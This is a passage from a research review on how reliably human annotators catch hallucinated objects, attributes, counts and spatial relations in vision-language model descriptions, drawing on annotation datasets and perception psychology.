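*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) describes VisionHall, a larger and more recent dataset for which 211 people, recruited through a public crowdsourcing platform, labeled 6,854 descriptions by twelve models. The raters clicked each wrong word and also assigned it to one of six types: object, attribute, number, spatial relation, text visible in the image, or fact, which covers named people and places. Here the instructions do include prepositions. If a caption reads "an apple on the table" and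 the apple is somewhere else, the rater clicks "on".

The team's first list of types had none for numbers. They added one after a pilot with 200 descriptions revealed frequent count errors. Without it, some raters might have left miscounts unmarked because no label fit.

VisionHall's raters searched descriptions averaging 174 words, and the errors they marked averaged between 1.2 words for numbers and 3.0 for facts. Wada and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed, and say only that pay was adequate for the participants' country of residence. They excluded responses that showed "suspicious behavior", which can remove people who click at random. This is less useful against missed errors, because a rater who overlooks an error leaves the text unmarked, as does a rater who checks a correct description.

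The team then made 20,000 synthetic training samples from descriptions in which the raters had marked no errors. A model inserted errors into these descriptions, and the training task was to find and repair them. Any hallucination the raters had missed therefore counted as correct text.

Even careful raters will produce different counts under different instructions. Under HAT's instructions, raters should click both "cat" and "sleeping" in "The cat is sleeping on the rug" when nothing is on the rug. Under VisionHall's, they should click only "apple" in "a red apple" when the object is a book. The share of wrong words in one dataset therefore can't be compared directly with the share in another.

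*Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adds a type called event hallucination, which covers an invented object and the story built around it, such as "a kangaroo is hopping near the zebras, seemingly foraging" when there is no kangaroo. This counts as one error, whereas a rater using separate types could count an invented object, a wrong action and a wrong relation.

People labelled only a small part of Hal-Eval. Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues, who were familiar with language and image research, judged three VLMs' descriptions of 50 COCO images. For the main evaluation set, which covers 10,000 images, GPT-4 rewrote captions to plant errors of each type and recorded where they were. A random check found that about 30% of GPT-4's annotations did not meet the team's criteria, so the team had GPT-4 filter and revise them. People then checked 100 cases from each half of the set and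 found 98% and 97% of the annotations accurate. These percentages measure how well GPT-4 planted and labelled errors, not how many natural errors a person would find.

### Rewriting the wrong part

A rater can also replace the wrong words with correct ones. In *RLHF-V* (2023), annotators rewrote the hallucinated segments of answers from Muffin, a VLM. The project used about 1,400 prompts, some from an existing training dataset and some written by GPT-4 to request image descriptions. The corrected answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrections, or about one correction for every 24 words.

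The result is a pair of texts that differ only where the annotator changed something. A model trained on such pairs learns to prefer the corrected wording rather than a particular length or style. An error the annotator missed appears in both texts, so the comparison doesn't train the model to avoid it. This is less harmful than in M-HalDetect, where training can reinforce the error.

Rewriting also demands more of raters than marking does. A rater has to count the lemons to correct "four lemons", but can flag the phrase just by suspecting that the number is wrong. Requiring a correction probably reduces false alarms, but it could also cause misses if a rater doubts a detail, can't tell what the right one is, and leaves the text unchanged.

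Of the corrections in *RLHF-V*, 41.2% involved objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other errors. VisionHall has almost the same share of object errors, 41.6%, but about three times the share of attribute errors, 31.1%. The two projects used different models and defined their categories differently, which may explain the gap. Both sets of figures cover only the errors that raters found, so if raters in one project were more likely to overlook a wrong colour or material, attribute errors would look rarer in that project than they were.

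### HalDec-Bench's verdict per sentence

The 2026 dataset HalDec-Bench has one of the best-documented annotation processes. Saito and colleagues asked raters whether every detail in a sentence matched the image. They chose whole sentences because they consider judgements about exact words more subjective, and because knowing which sentence is wrong already makes the error easier to find.

The sentences that VLMs wrote for this dataset average 17 words, so one label covers several details, and a second error in a sentence doesn't change it. Many of the errors are small. In a description of a pizza, for instance, one sentence's only mistake is saying that a person in the background is "holding" a glass of wine.

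The team selected and supervised its raters in several steps:

1. Five annotators labelled 100 images in a pilot. The researchers reviewed all of their labels and gave no further work to anyone who fell short. Those who passed became trusted annotators.
2. Each trusted annotator received between 1,000 and 2,000 images. The researchers checked the quality after every batch of about 200, and an annotator whose work was not good enough had to redo the batch before continuing.
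3. The team combined the labels in several rounds of voting, in which trusted annotators' votes counted for more.
4. The researchers then applied the review rule from the first section: one flag from a trusted annotator, or two from any annotators, led them to check the sentence themselves.

The review rule in the last step deliberately treats the two labels differently because, as Saito and colleagues explain, hallucinations are harder to detect reliably than correctness. One trusted annotator who marks a hallucination is enough to send the sentence to the researchers for review. Under a simple majority vote, two raters who overlooked the error could outvote the one who saw it.

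The rule could let through an error that only one ordinary annotator noticed, as well as the errors that everyone missed. To save money, the team had a single vetted annotator label the descriptions by two of the ten VLMs, Gemma-3 and Qwen 2.5, so no second rater could notice what the first had missed. These descriptions make up about 5% of the VLM sentences.

Sentences marked as wrong are most common in the second to fourth positions of a description, and rarer in the first position and after the sixth. Saito and colleagues suggest that descriptions open with a general overview and close with general remarks, which leave less room for error. That is plausible, but raters may also have missed more errors towards the end of long descriptions because they were paying less attention. The labels alone can't separate the two explanations.

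### How many misses a 97% audit allows

In the audit described in the first section, the researchers judged 97% of 539 labels correct, which leaves about 16 wrong ones. That section's estimate that annotation may have caught as few as 84% of the errors was based on the error rate of the whole dataset, including sentences paired with AI-generated images. For VLM descriptions alone, 15% of the sentences are labelled as wrong, which would be about 81 of the 539.

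The detection rate then depends on what the 16 mistakes were.

| The 16 wrong labels | Real errors in the sample | Errors caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 65 | 65 | 100% |
| Half misses, half false alarms | 81 | 73 | 90% |
| All misses | 97 | 81 | 83% |

The estimates in the lower part of the table are more realistic. The researchers could remove most false alarms during their review, but they did not review sentences that everyone had passed. Most of the remaining mistakes are therefore probably misses, which would put the detection rate between 83% and 90%.

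However, the detection rate could be below 83%, because the sample is small. Finding 16 wrong labels in 539 sentences is compatible with a true rate of wrong labels between about 1.8% and 4.8%. If the rate were 4.8% and every wrong label were a missed hallucination, detection would be about 76%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the sentences came from only 100 images and errors in the same image may be related.

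The auditors may also have missed errors. They belonged to the team that had made the final decisions on flagged sentences, and they looked at the same images. An error that escaped the annotators is harder to spot than average, so an auditor can easily overlook it too and confirm the label "correct". If the auditors found only half of the errors the annotators had missed, the sample would contain 32 misses instead of 16, and the detection rate would fall to about 72%. No one has measured the auditors' detection rate, so one-half is only an illustration.

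The average may also hide large differences between models. Suppose that annotators overlooked errors in 3% of every model's sentences. They would then have caught 90% of the sentences with errors from the older ShareGPT captioner, which had 26.6% of its sentences labelled wrong, but only 68% of those from GPT-5, which had 6.5% labelled wrong. The miss rate may also differ between models, and a single audit figure for the whole dataset can't show how. ShareGPT's sentences contain more errors to overlook, but Saito and colleagues describe the errors of stronger models as subtler. These differences matter more as models improve, because when few errors remain, even a small number of misses is a large share of them.

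### What happens to doubtful cases

Even careful raters find some statements hard to judge. In one example from HAT's instructions, a caption describes a child as smiling, but the image shows only the child's back. The datasets differ in how they handle such statements.

| Dataset | What the rater does with "smiling" | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| HAT (Petryk and colleagues) | Clicks the word | Counts as a hallucination |
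| M-HalDetect (Gunjal and colleagues) | Can mark the segment "Unsure" | The sentence counts as inaccurate when the team converts segments to sentence labels |
| HalDec-Bench (Saito and colleagues) | Can label the sentence "unknown" | The team leaves the sentence out |
| VisionHall (Wada and colleagues) | Has no instruction for doubtful cases | Depends on whether the rater clicks the word |

HAT's rule fits the definition of a hallucination as anything the image contradicts or does not support, and raters don't have to guess. But it gives clear mistakes and unverifiable details the same label, so a high error count may partly reflect how strict the raters were.

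The "unknown" label in HalDec-Bench covers statements about objects too small to recognise and about invisible things, such as a smell or the wind. Leaving these statements out makes sense in a test of automatic detectors, since nobody can score a detector fairly without a reliable answer. The published sentence counts and error rates therefore exclude them.

Leaving out cases that raters label "unknown" also makes detection look better. Suppose a set of descriptions contains 100 real errors. Eighty are clear, and raters catch 72 of them. The other 20 concern tiny or half-hidden objects, and raters would catch 8 if they had to decide, for an overall detection rate of 80%. If they label those 20 "unknown" instead and the project drops them, the rate rises to 90%, although the raters are no better at finding errors. Raters could also use the label to avoid tedious work, such as counting the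 people in a crowd, even when a patient rater could find the answer.

The 83% estimate for HalDec-Bench has the same limitation. It covers only errors in sentences that the annotators thought they could judge, so they probably caught a smaller share of all the VLMs' errors.

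## Invented objects, colours, counts and spatial relations

Each kind of claim needs a different check. To confirm that a spoon is absent, a rater has to search the whole image. Checking the colour of a mug only requires looking at the mug, but the rater has to decide whether it is white or cream. Counting takes time, and left and right depend on the point of view. These differences affect how often raters are right and whether their mistakes are misses or false alarms.

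In *VALSE*, Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) showed people several kinds of error under the same conditions while building a test for VLMs. They took true sentences about photographs and changed a word or phrase in each to make it false. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each image alongside both sentences, with the differing words in bold. They could answer that only the first sentence was accurate, only the second, both or neither, or that they could not tell. All 63 workers had passed a trial round.

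The table gives the share of pairs for which the workers chose only the true sentence. The "average worker" column is calculated the same way as the range for FOIL-COCO's raters. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha over the five possible answers.

| What differs between the sentences | Pairs | At least two of three right | All three right | Average worker | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 534 | 94.6% | 76.8% | 89–90% | 0.61 |
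| One noun (from FOIL-COCO) | 1,000 | 94.3% | 81.1% | 90–92% | 0.53 |
| Number, both between 0 and 3 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 63.7% | 81–85% | 0.42 |
| Number, true one 4 or more, false one 0 to 3 | 756 | 91.4% | 69.0% | 84–87% | 0.39 |
| Number, mixed sizes | 1,000 | 86.8% | 59.8% | 78–82% | 0.36 |
| Preposition, such as "on" or "underneath" | 614 | 87.1% | 52.3% | 76–80% | 0.21 |

These percentages mainly show how clear-cut each kind of error is once someone is looking at the right words. They are not detection rates. A worker who failed to choose the true sentence may have overlooked a real error, but the altered sentence may also have been true, or the original may have been wrong. The task was also easier than ordinary annotation because bold type showed the workers what to check.

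### Invented objects

A model can get an object wrong by giving a visible thing the wrong name or by mentioning a thing that isn't there, and Jiang and colleagues include both in one definition. If a description calls a bicycle a motorcycle, the rater finds the bicycle and compares it with the word. If a description adds a spoon to a table without one, the rater has no particular place to look. A rater who inspects 30 things one by one will find a real spoon after about 15 on average, but has to inspect all 30 to be sure there is none.

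If a rater looks for an invented spoon, gives up early and concludes that it is absent, the rater is still right, but the same habit would produce a false alarm for a real spoon half hidden behind a bowl. Raters miss the invented spoon when they don't look for it, mistake something else for it, or know that their search was incomplete and give the description the benefit of the doubt. The last two are most likely in cluttered scenes and backgrounds, where a dark shape by a distant wall could be the bicycle that the description mentions.

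FOIL-COCO's detection rate mostly reflects the easier case, in which the photograph contains something to compare with the swapped noun. In *VALSE*, the average worker chose correctly on 90% to 92% of a sample of the same data, almost the same as the 89% to 91% for FOIL-COCO's own raters. Putting the swapped word in bold apparently made little difference, though the comparison is rough because the workers in *VALSE* also had to accept the true caption.

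The pairs about whether an object is present come closer to testing whether people notice added objects. Parcalabescu and colleagues built these pairs, such as "There are no animals shown" and "There are animals shown", from "how many" questions about photographs. The answer to half of the questions was zero, so the false sentence claimed an absent object in half of the pairs and denied a present one in the rest. All three workers were right on 76.8% of the pairs, but the team does not report the two halves separately. Claims about a broad category like "animals" may also be easier to check than claims about a spoon, because seeing any animal is enough to answer.

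Some disputes are about what to call an object. If a photograph shows a teddy bear and the description mentions "a bear", a rater can reasonably accept or reject it. COCO's 80 object categories list bears and teddy bears separately, so a check against its labels could count the bear as invented. A dog on a poster, a person in a mirror and a horse with only its tail visible raise similar questions. Wada and colleagues instructed VisionHall's raters to mark errors in naming specific objects or entities but gave no rule for toys, pictures or reflections, so two raters could both see everything in the image and still label the description differently.

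A model is less likely to be wrong when it uses a more general name. "An animal" is true of a dog, a wolf and a fox, while "a wolf" is true of only one of them. To recognise that "a wolf" is wrong, the rater must be able to tell a wolf from a similar dog, which takes knowledge as well as good eyesight. The same applies to breeds of dog, models of car and kinds of pasta.

### Colours, materials and states

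For an attribute, the rater usually knows where to look, so the search is short. The difficulty lies in deciding whether the word fits.

The colour a camera records depends on both the object and the light. A white mug under a warm lamp produces orange pixels, but most people still see a white mug because their visual system corrects for the lamp's colour. This correction can fail when a picture gives few clues about the lighting. In 2015, a photograph of a blue and black dress spread online because many people saw it as white and gold. A rater who saw it that way would accept "a white and gold dress" even after looking carefully, and looking again might not help.

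Many colour words also have vague boundaries. People disagree about whether a turquoise shirt is blue or green, and whether a beige wall is cream. Size words are even less definite, since "a large dog" has no agreed minimum size. VisionHall's instructions give a clear example of an attribute error, "a blue apple" when the apple isn't blue, but they give no rule for how much a shade must differ from the colour named before a rater should mark an error. A strict rater and a lenient one could therefore find very different numbers of colour errors in the same descriptions.

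Material is harder to identify than colour because raters must infer it from texture, shine and shape. Painted metal can look like plastic, and a printed surface like wood. Even so, people often accept a stated material without much thought, as with the supposedly wooden boat in the study by Pang and colleagues.

States such as open, wet, asleep or parked often depend on what happened before or after the photograph. A cat with its eyes closed may be asleep or resting, and a car on a road may be moving or waiting. If a description picks one of these, even a careful rater can't tell from the image whether it is right. A rater who marks only what the image contradicts won't mark it as an error.

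There is very little data on how often people catch attribute errors. *VALSE* has no test of colour, material or state. The EEG study by Zhu and colleagues is the only one with a detection rate for attributes, 86.2%, but that rate comes from just 26 sentences: 11 about counts, 10 about states and 5 about actions. They give no separate figure for each group, and none of these studies gives a direct detection rate for colour or material.

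This gap is serious because attribute errors are common. In the VisionHall project, 34.7% of the errors in GPT-4o's descriptions concerned attributes and 30.1% concerned objects. For the smaller of two Qwen models, the shares were 33.8% and 27.3%, while the larger made slightly more object errors than attribute errors. Numbers accounted for 6% to 10% of each model's errors, and relations for 7% to 11%.

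### Counts

People can recognise up to about four items almost at once, without counting them, which psychologists call subitising. In typical laboratory experiments, each additional item within this range adds about 40 to 100 milliseconds to the response time. Beyond it, people have to count or estimate. Counting adds roughly 250 to 350 milliseconds per item, so counting 20 people in a photograph takes about five seconds, and longer if they overlap. Estimating is faster, but the typical error grows with the number of items.

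People count objects very accurately when they take their time. Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CountVideoBench*, asked 20 volunteers to count cubes or spheres in 104 computer-generated scenes, each containing 5 to 50 objects. The volunteers saw ten frames from a short video in which the camera turned but the objects stayed still. They could pause, step back and take as long as they liked. Their counts were exactly right 90.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the best models on the same scenes.

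Accuracy declined gradually as the number of objects grew.

| Objects in the scene | Exact counts |
|---|---|
| The smallest numbers, from 5 | about 99% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 40 | 85% |
| 50 | 74% |

A small, constant risk of skipping an object or counting it twice would produce a decline much like this. If the risk is e for each object and mistakes don't cancel out, the chance of counting n objects correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. The results for 20 and 40 objects both give an e of about 0.4%. At 50 objects, careful people miscount about a quarter of the time, which raises e to about 0.6%, perhaps because people tire or lose their place.

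These slips differed from person to person. The least accurate volunteer was right on 71.2% of the scenes, and two were right on all of them. When Chapus and colleagues took the most common answer for each scene, it was always correct. In FOIL-COCO, several raters tended to overlook the same swapped nouns, so a majority vote helped less. Extra raters should therefore be more useful for large counts than for objects, if they all actually count.

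The scenes were much easier than photographs in some respects, because all the objects in a scene had the same shape and colour and stood apart on a plain background, with lines that helped people keep their place. But the camera moved, so some objects could leave the view, and the volunteers had to remember which ones they had already counted. The study had no scenes with fewer than five objects, and it measured counting rather than checking someone else's count.

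Checking a number is easier in one way, because a rater can miscount and still catch an error. If a picture shows 50 people and the description says 45, a rater who counts 49 will reject the description, and will miss the error only by counting exactly 45. In the experiment, 98.8% of the answers were within about 10% of the true number, so a wrong number outside that margin would have matched a volunteer's count in at most 1.2% of cases. But when the description is right, any miscount makes the rater reject it. Raters who count will therefore miss few errors but wrongly reject some correct large numbers. If they only estimate, they will probably accept the 45 in the example.

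Small numbers cause trouble for a different reason. In *VALSE*, all three workers chose the true sentence for only 63.7% of the pairs in which both numbers were between 0 and 3. People can recognise such numbers almost instantly, so a limit on counting can't explain this. The share rose to 69.0% when the true number was at least four and the false one no more than three, pairs in which the two numbers were often further apart. When a description is off by one, the judgement can depend on whether the person counts a half-hidden zebra or a reflection.

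The wording of a claim also affects how hard a count is to check. *TallyQA* (Acharya, Kafle and Kanan, 2018) distinguishes simple questions, such as "How many dogs are there?", from complex ones, such as "How many dogs are eating?", which require a person to judge each dog before counting it. A rater who judges correctly 98% of the time whether a man is wearing glasses would judge all eight men in a picture correctly only 85% of the time (0.98⁸), assuming the mistakes are independent.

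Acharya and colleagues deliberately made their complex questions hard. They told question writers to ask how many men wore glasses only if the picture also contained men without glasses. For questions with the answer zero, they suggested asking about a missing property, such as spots on a dog without any. A wrong count in a description can also depend on an attribute. To check "three people wearing helmets", a rater has to count the people and check for helmets at the same time.

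The *TallyQA* paper gives no human accuracy, so the dataset cannot serve as a baseline for people. Its selection rule does hint at how often people disagree. For questions taken from VQA2, an earlier collection of questions about images, the team required at least 5 of 10 annotators to give the same answer, so up to half could have answered differently. Most of the correct answers are small numbers, and always answering "one" would be right for 53.5% of the simple test questions. If VLM descriptions also mention mostly small numbers, disputes about what to count may matter more than mistakes in counting.

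### Spatial relations

To check a spatial claim, a rater has to find two objects, decide whose point of view applies and then compare their positions. The second step often goes unnoticed. A frame of reference is the coordinate system that gives a word like "left" its meaning. In a relative frame, directions depend on the viewer, while in an intrinsic frame they depend on one of the objects. In an intrinsic frame, "behind the chair" means on the side with the backrest, wherever the viewer stands. An absolute frame uses fixed directions such as north, which English speakers rarely use for objects in a room.

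*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) shows a potted plant that is to the left of a bench for the viewer but to the right for someone sitting on the bench. The team told annotators to accept a statement if it was true from either point of view. By contrast, *Neuro-Symbolic Spatio-Temporal Reasoning* (2022) reports that in CLEVR, a dataset of questions about images, left and right always mean the sides of the image.

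Whether a left-right description is wrong can depend on the rule used. Suppose a woman is facing the camera and a dog is beside her, on the viewer's left and her own right. Under the either-frame rule, "The dog is to the left of the woman" and "The dog is to the right of the woman" are both true, so a VLM can't make a left-right error about this dog. Under CLEVR's rule, the second sentence is wrong. VisionHall's instructions don't specify which frame to use for left and right.

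Annotators mostly use the viewer's frame of reference for left and right. Liu and colleagues examined 616 true statements about left and right in their dataset and found that 84% were true only in the viewer's frame, 11% only in the object's own frame, and 5% in both. A rater who always used the viewer's frame would therefore wrongly reject about one in nine of these statements. The object's own frame was more common when the statement involved a person (16%) than when it didn't (9%), a statistically significant difference. The wording can also determine the frame. "Her left hand" always means the woman's own left, while "to her left" can mean her left or the viewer's.

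The dataset also provides the best figures on how well people judge spatial claims. Annotators built it from pairs of photographs containing the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop. For each pair, they chose a relation that was true of one photograph and false of the other, which produced one true and one false item. At least three other people then judged each item without seeing the original label. They had 90 minutes for 500 items, or about 11 seconds per item.

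Everyone agreed with the original label on 69.1% of the 12,809 items, and at least two thirds did on another 16.5%. The team dropped the rest. These shares imply that the average person agreed with the original label on roughly 80% to 85% of the full set.

After the selection, two new annotators judged 500 of the remaining items and were right 95.4% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, was 0.895 between the two annotators and the existing labels. If half of the 500 items were false, the annotators detected between 91% and 100% of the false ones, depending on whether their mistakes were all missed errors or all false alarms. This is a good result, but for statements on which most people had already agreed. If the two annotators had also judged the dropped items and matched the original label on half of them, their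 overall accuracy would have been about 89%.

The photographs were also relatively clear, because the team left out images that had more than one object of either kind or in which an object was very small. A rater checking a VLM's description of a busy street may first have to work out which of several cars the description refers to.

Liu and colleagues looked at 100 items on which annotators disagreed. About 30 contained annotation mistakes, and the others were ambiguous. Disagreement was high for "at the side of" and "in front of", which can depend on the direction an object faces, and for "near" and "close to", which have no fixed distance. Annotators disagreed least about parts and wholes and about whether one thing was inside another, which a rater can judge without choosing a point of view.

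Depth and facing direction can also be hard to perceive. A photograph is flat, so a rater has to use each object's size, its height in the picture and what it hides to judge which is further away. To judge "facing", the rater has to know which side of the object is the front, which is obvious for a person but less so for a hair drier. A car's reflection in a mirror can make both judgements harder.

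For prepositions in *VALSE*, all three workers chose the true sentence in only 52.3% of the pairs, the lowest share in the table. Yet many of the false sentences were implausible even without the photograph. GPT-1, an early language model that received only the text, picked the true sentence in 77.2% of the pairs that the team kept. The workers had the image and the text, with the differing words in bold, and still often disagreed. Ambiguous prepositions probably explain more of this disagreement than misperception of the images, though the team doesn't report the reasons for workers' choices.

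### Which kind is hardest

In *VALSE*, people agreed most about objects, less about numbers and least about prepositions. The gap between objects and prepositions is too large to be chance, but missed errors, ambiguous sentences and wrong captions all contribute to it. In the EEG study, relation errors were the easiest to catch, but the differences between kinds of error weren't significant. Only 13 sentences contained a relation error, so one sentence that everyone missed would have lowered the detection rate for relations by 7.7 percentage points, which is more than the 4.7-point gap between relations and attributes.

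The data therefore don't establish a ranking of the four kinds of hallucination by how often people detect them. People disagree about many spatial statements, but judge them well once the ambiguous ones are removed. For counts, accuracy depends on whether the rater actually counts. For colours and materials, there isn't enough evidence to say how good people are even under favourable conditions.

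The table lists the best available human figure for each kind. These figures come from different tasks, so their order does not show which kind is hardest.

| Kind | Human figure | Task | Source | Direct detection rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 89–91% caught by the average rater (calculated) | Judging a short caption with one swapped noun | Shekhar and colleagues | Yes, mostly for misnamed objects; none for added objects alone |
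| Attribute error | 86.2% caught | Judging a sentence from memory; the category includes counts and actions | Zhu and colleagues | Only for the mixed category; none for colour or material |
| Count error | 90.8% of counts exactly right | Counting 5 to 50 separate objects without a time limit | Chapus and colleagues | No |
| Relation error | 95.4% of verdicts right | Judging one spatial statement, after removal of disputed items | Liu and colleagues | Not from this task; 90.9% in the EEG study, from 13 sentences |

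## Why raters overlook errors

To catch a hallucination, a rater has to read the claim, decide to check it, find the relevant part of the image, compare it with the words and report the mismatch. If any step fails, the error stays unmarked. If the steps fail independently, a rater who completes each one 95% of the time catches only 77% of errors (0.95⁵).

A rater's label doesn't show which step failed. Psychologists have studied each step separately, but mostly in tasks other than checking image descriptions.

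| Step | How it can fail | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The rater passes over a wrong word that fits the topic | Trivia questions |
| Deciding | The rater accepts a plausible claim without checking it | Trivia questions; indirectly, image descriptions |
| Finding | The rater doesn't notice the relevant detail, or misses a second error after finding one | Laboratory searches and radiology |
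| Comparing | The rater relies on a faulty memory of the image, or runs short of time | Memory for rooms, simple drawings, and image descriptions judged from memory |
| Responding | The rater lets a doubtful sentence pass because errors are rare | Laboratory searches and mammography |

Evidence from other tasks shows how people can fail, but not how often raters fail in the same way when they check a VLM's description.

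### Reading past a wrong word

People can miss a wrong word in a sentence even when they know the fact it contradicts. In the standard example, people are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most answer "two", even if they know that the Bible story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review research on the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong name in a question, and add four experiments. In the original 1981 study, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be wrong. Participants still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the wrong questions, although they knew the right name. The illusion was stronger when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and it disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon.

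The leading explanation is partial matching. A reader compares the whole sentence with what they know and accepts it once enough of it fits. When the question is how many animals Moses took on the ark, the animals, the ark and a biblical figure fit well enough that the reader barely checks the name.

People seem to miss mistakes rather than notice and politely ignore them. Reder and Kusbit asked one group to answer questions literally and another to overlook small mistakes, and the second group found the task easier. If people normally noticed the mistakes, overlooking them would have taken an extra step and made the task harder.

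Speckmann and Unkelbach also ruled out ignorance as the main cause. In one experiment, 200 online workers answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong term. Every question included the option that it could not be answered in this form, and the instructions explained when to choose it. Afterwards, the workers had to supply the right term. Even on questions where they could, they had fallen for the wrong version 52% of the time.

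Many hallucinations fit their context, as "Moses" does. An invented spoon is plausible in a kitchen, while an invented surfboard would stand out as "Nixon" does. For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image, so that the picture gave no useful information, and measured the probability that Llama 4 assigned to the wording. On average, the wrong sentences were more probable than the correct ones. The test measured a model rather than human readers, but it suggests that odd wording gives raters little help in finding naturally occurring errors. In FOIL-COCO, by contrast, the text alone revealed most of the swapped nouns.

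The illusion is probably weaker in annotation than in trivia, because a question directs attention to the answer, whereas a rater has to judge whether a statement is true. When Erickson and Mattson used true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, the error rate fell from 52.3% to 26.5%. A rater can also look at the image instead of relying on memory, but that only helps if the rater notices the word and thinks to check it.

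### Deciding what to check

A detailed description contains more claims than most people will check one by one. Raters are likely to check only the ones that seem doubtful, so they tend to miss errors that sound as plausible as the accurate claims.

The study by Pang and colleagues gives the closest evidence from image descriptions. Most people wrongly accepted that a boat was made of wood, and people typically answered long before the time limit. The quick answers suggest that people skipped checking the image, but the team can't confirm this because they did not record where people looked.

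Fluent wording may make raters more likely to overlook errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach report that the Moses illusion weakened when Song and Schwarz made the questions harder to read, perhaps because the difficulty made people read more critically. VLM descriptions are nearly always easy to read. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 user study in which fluent, professional-sounding AI text misled people more easily, though the study did not involve images.

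Raters can also come to trust a description because its early claims are correct, and then miss errors in later ones. A rater who checks the table, the mug and the bowl and finds all three correct has some reason to believe the next claim too. With a good model the next claim usually is correct, which makes this habit hard to break. This explanation follows from how people generally learn whom to trust, but neither Pang's team nor Zhu's tested it.

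Raters miss some errors even when they don't skip any claims. In the EEG study by Zhu and colleagues, participants judged one sentence at a time, shown word by word, and still missed about 12% of the errors.

### Finding the detail in the image

A rater who decides to check a claim still has to notice the relevant part of the picture. People can look straight at something without seeing it if their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, many viewers busy with another task failed to notice an actor in a gorilla suit.

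Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case, and most of the radiologists missed it.

Overlooking part of a picture better explains why raters miss wrong details about real objects than why they miss invented objects, which aren't there to overlook. In the HalDec-Bench description of a pizza, for example, a person in the background is supposedly holding a glass of wine. A rater who checks that the person is there may not notice what the person's hands are doing.

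*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* points out that nobody in the gorilla experiments was looking for a gorilla. Raters also differ from the radiologists in this respect, because they are looking for errors, though they don't know which kind they will find. Their task is closer to the problem of incidental findings in radiology, in which a doctor examines a scan for one disease and should also report anything else that is wrong.

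*How did I miss that?* describes a laboratory version of that problem. Twelve people searched displays for several targets at once. Some targets were specific objects, and others were categories, any member of which counted. In one experiment, when a display contained a single target, people missed 3.6% of the specific targets and 36.6% of the categorical ones. They knew about all the targets in advance, so surprise can't explain the gap.

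The comparison suggests that "find anything wrong with this description" is a much harder instruction to follow than "check whether the mug is blue". The comparison is inexact because a description also gives the rater specific details to check, and a rater who reads "blue mug" and decides to check it is then doing a specific search. The broad instruction matters most before that, while the rater is still scanning the text and the picture for anything that seems off.

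#### Missing the second error

Finding one error can make a person less likely to find another. Radiologists named this satisfaction of search because they thought a doctor who had found one abnormality felt satisfied and stopped looking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) traces more than 50 years of research on it. The same pattern appears in laboratory tasks as simple as finding two letter Ts.

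The name "satisfaction of search" is misleading. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Berbaum and colleagues showed that stopping early does not cause these misses, and many researchers now use the neutral term "subsequent search misses". One alternative explanation is that a person who has found one target keeps looking for similar ones. A rater who has just found a wrong colour might then pay more attention to other colours than to positions.

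Researchers also dispute the size of the effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual way of calculating it is biased and can produce an effect where there is none. When they corrected for this bias in two of their own datasets, the modest effects they had found were no longer significant.

A rater can seem more likely to miss a second error after finding a first, even when the first find has no influence. Suppose a description has two errors, and a rater catches each with a probability of 80%, regardless of the other. The rater then catches both in 64% of cases, exactly one in 32% and neither in 4%. If a researcher considers only the 96% of cases with at least one catch, the rater found the other error in 64 out of 96, or 67%, instead of 80%.

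A rater who finds one error and misses a second will still give the same verdict on the whole description, because one error is enough to decide it, but the missed error will go unmarked in span annotation or uncorrected in a rewrite. That raters miss second errors in image descriptions is an inference from other search tasks. The human-written answers in SHEEP can't test it, because each was supposed to contain exactly one mistake.

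### Comparing the words with the picture

Most annotation tools keep the image on the screen, but raters can't look at it and the text at the same time, so they have to carry some information from one to the other in memory. A rater who studies the image first and then reads a whole paragraph relies on memory even more.

People tend to remember seeing objects that a scene normally contains, even when they were absent. In an experiment by Brewer and Treyens (1981), students waited briefly in an academic's office and afterwards listed what they had seen. About three in ten listed books, but the office had none. A rater can therefore make the same mistake as a VLM that adds a likely object to a scene. If the VLM adds a spoon to its description of a kitchen, the rater may falsely remember seeing one and not look at the image again.

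In the EEG study, participants judged every sentence after the image had disappeared, which makes it the relevant test on image descriptions. They detected most clear errors from memory but also misjudged some correct sentences. Zhu and colleagues did not compare expected objects with unexpected ones, so their results don't show how much of the problem comes from false memories of this kind.

Checking a sentence against a picture takes time, even with the picture in view. Clark and Chase (1972) had people judge short sentences about whether a star was above or below a plus sign in a picture. People needed roughly two seconds to read and judge a sentence, slightly longer if it was false, and longer again if it contained "not". These comparisons were about as easy as possible, since each involved only two symbols and one relation.

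The descriptions in VisionHall average 174 words. If one of them made 40 checkable claims, to take an illustrative number, spending two seconds on each would take 80 seconds, plus any time needed to find small objects, count or work out whose left is meant. A rater who finished that description in half a minute couldn't have checked every claim.

### Letting a doubtful sentence pass

In the last step, raters flag something only if their suspicion passes a threshold, which changes with how often errors occur. When the things people are looking for are rare, they miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

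Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) made the effect widely known with a search task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

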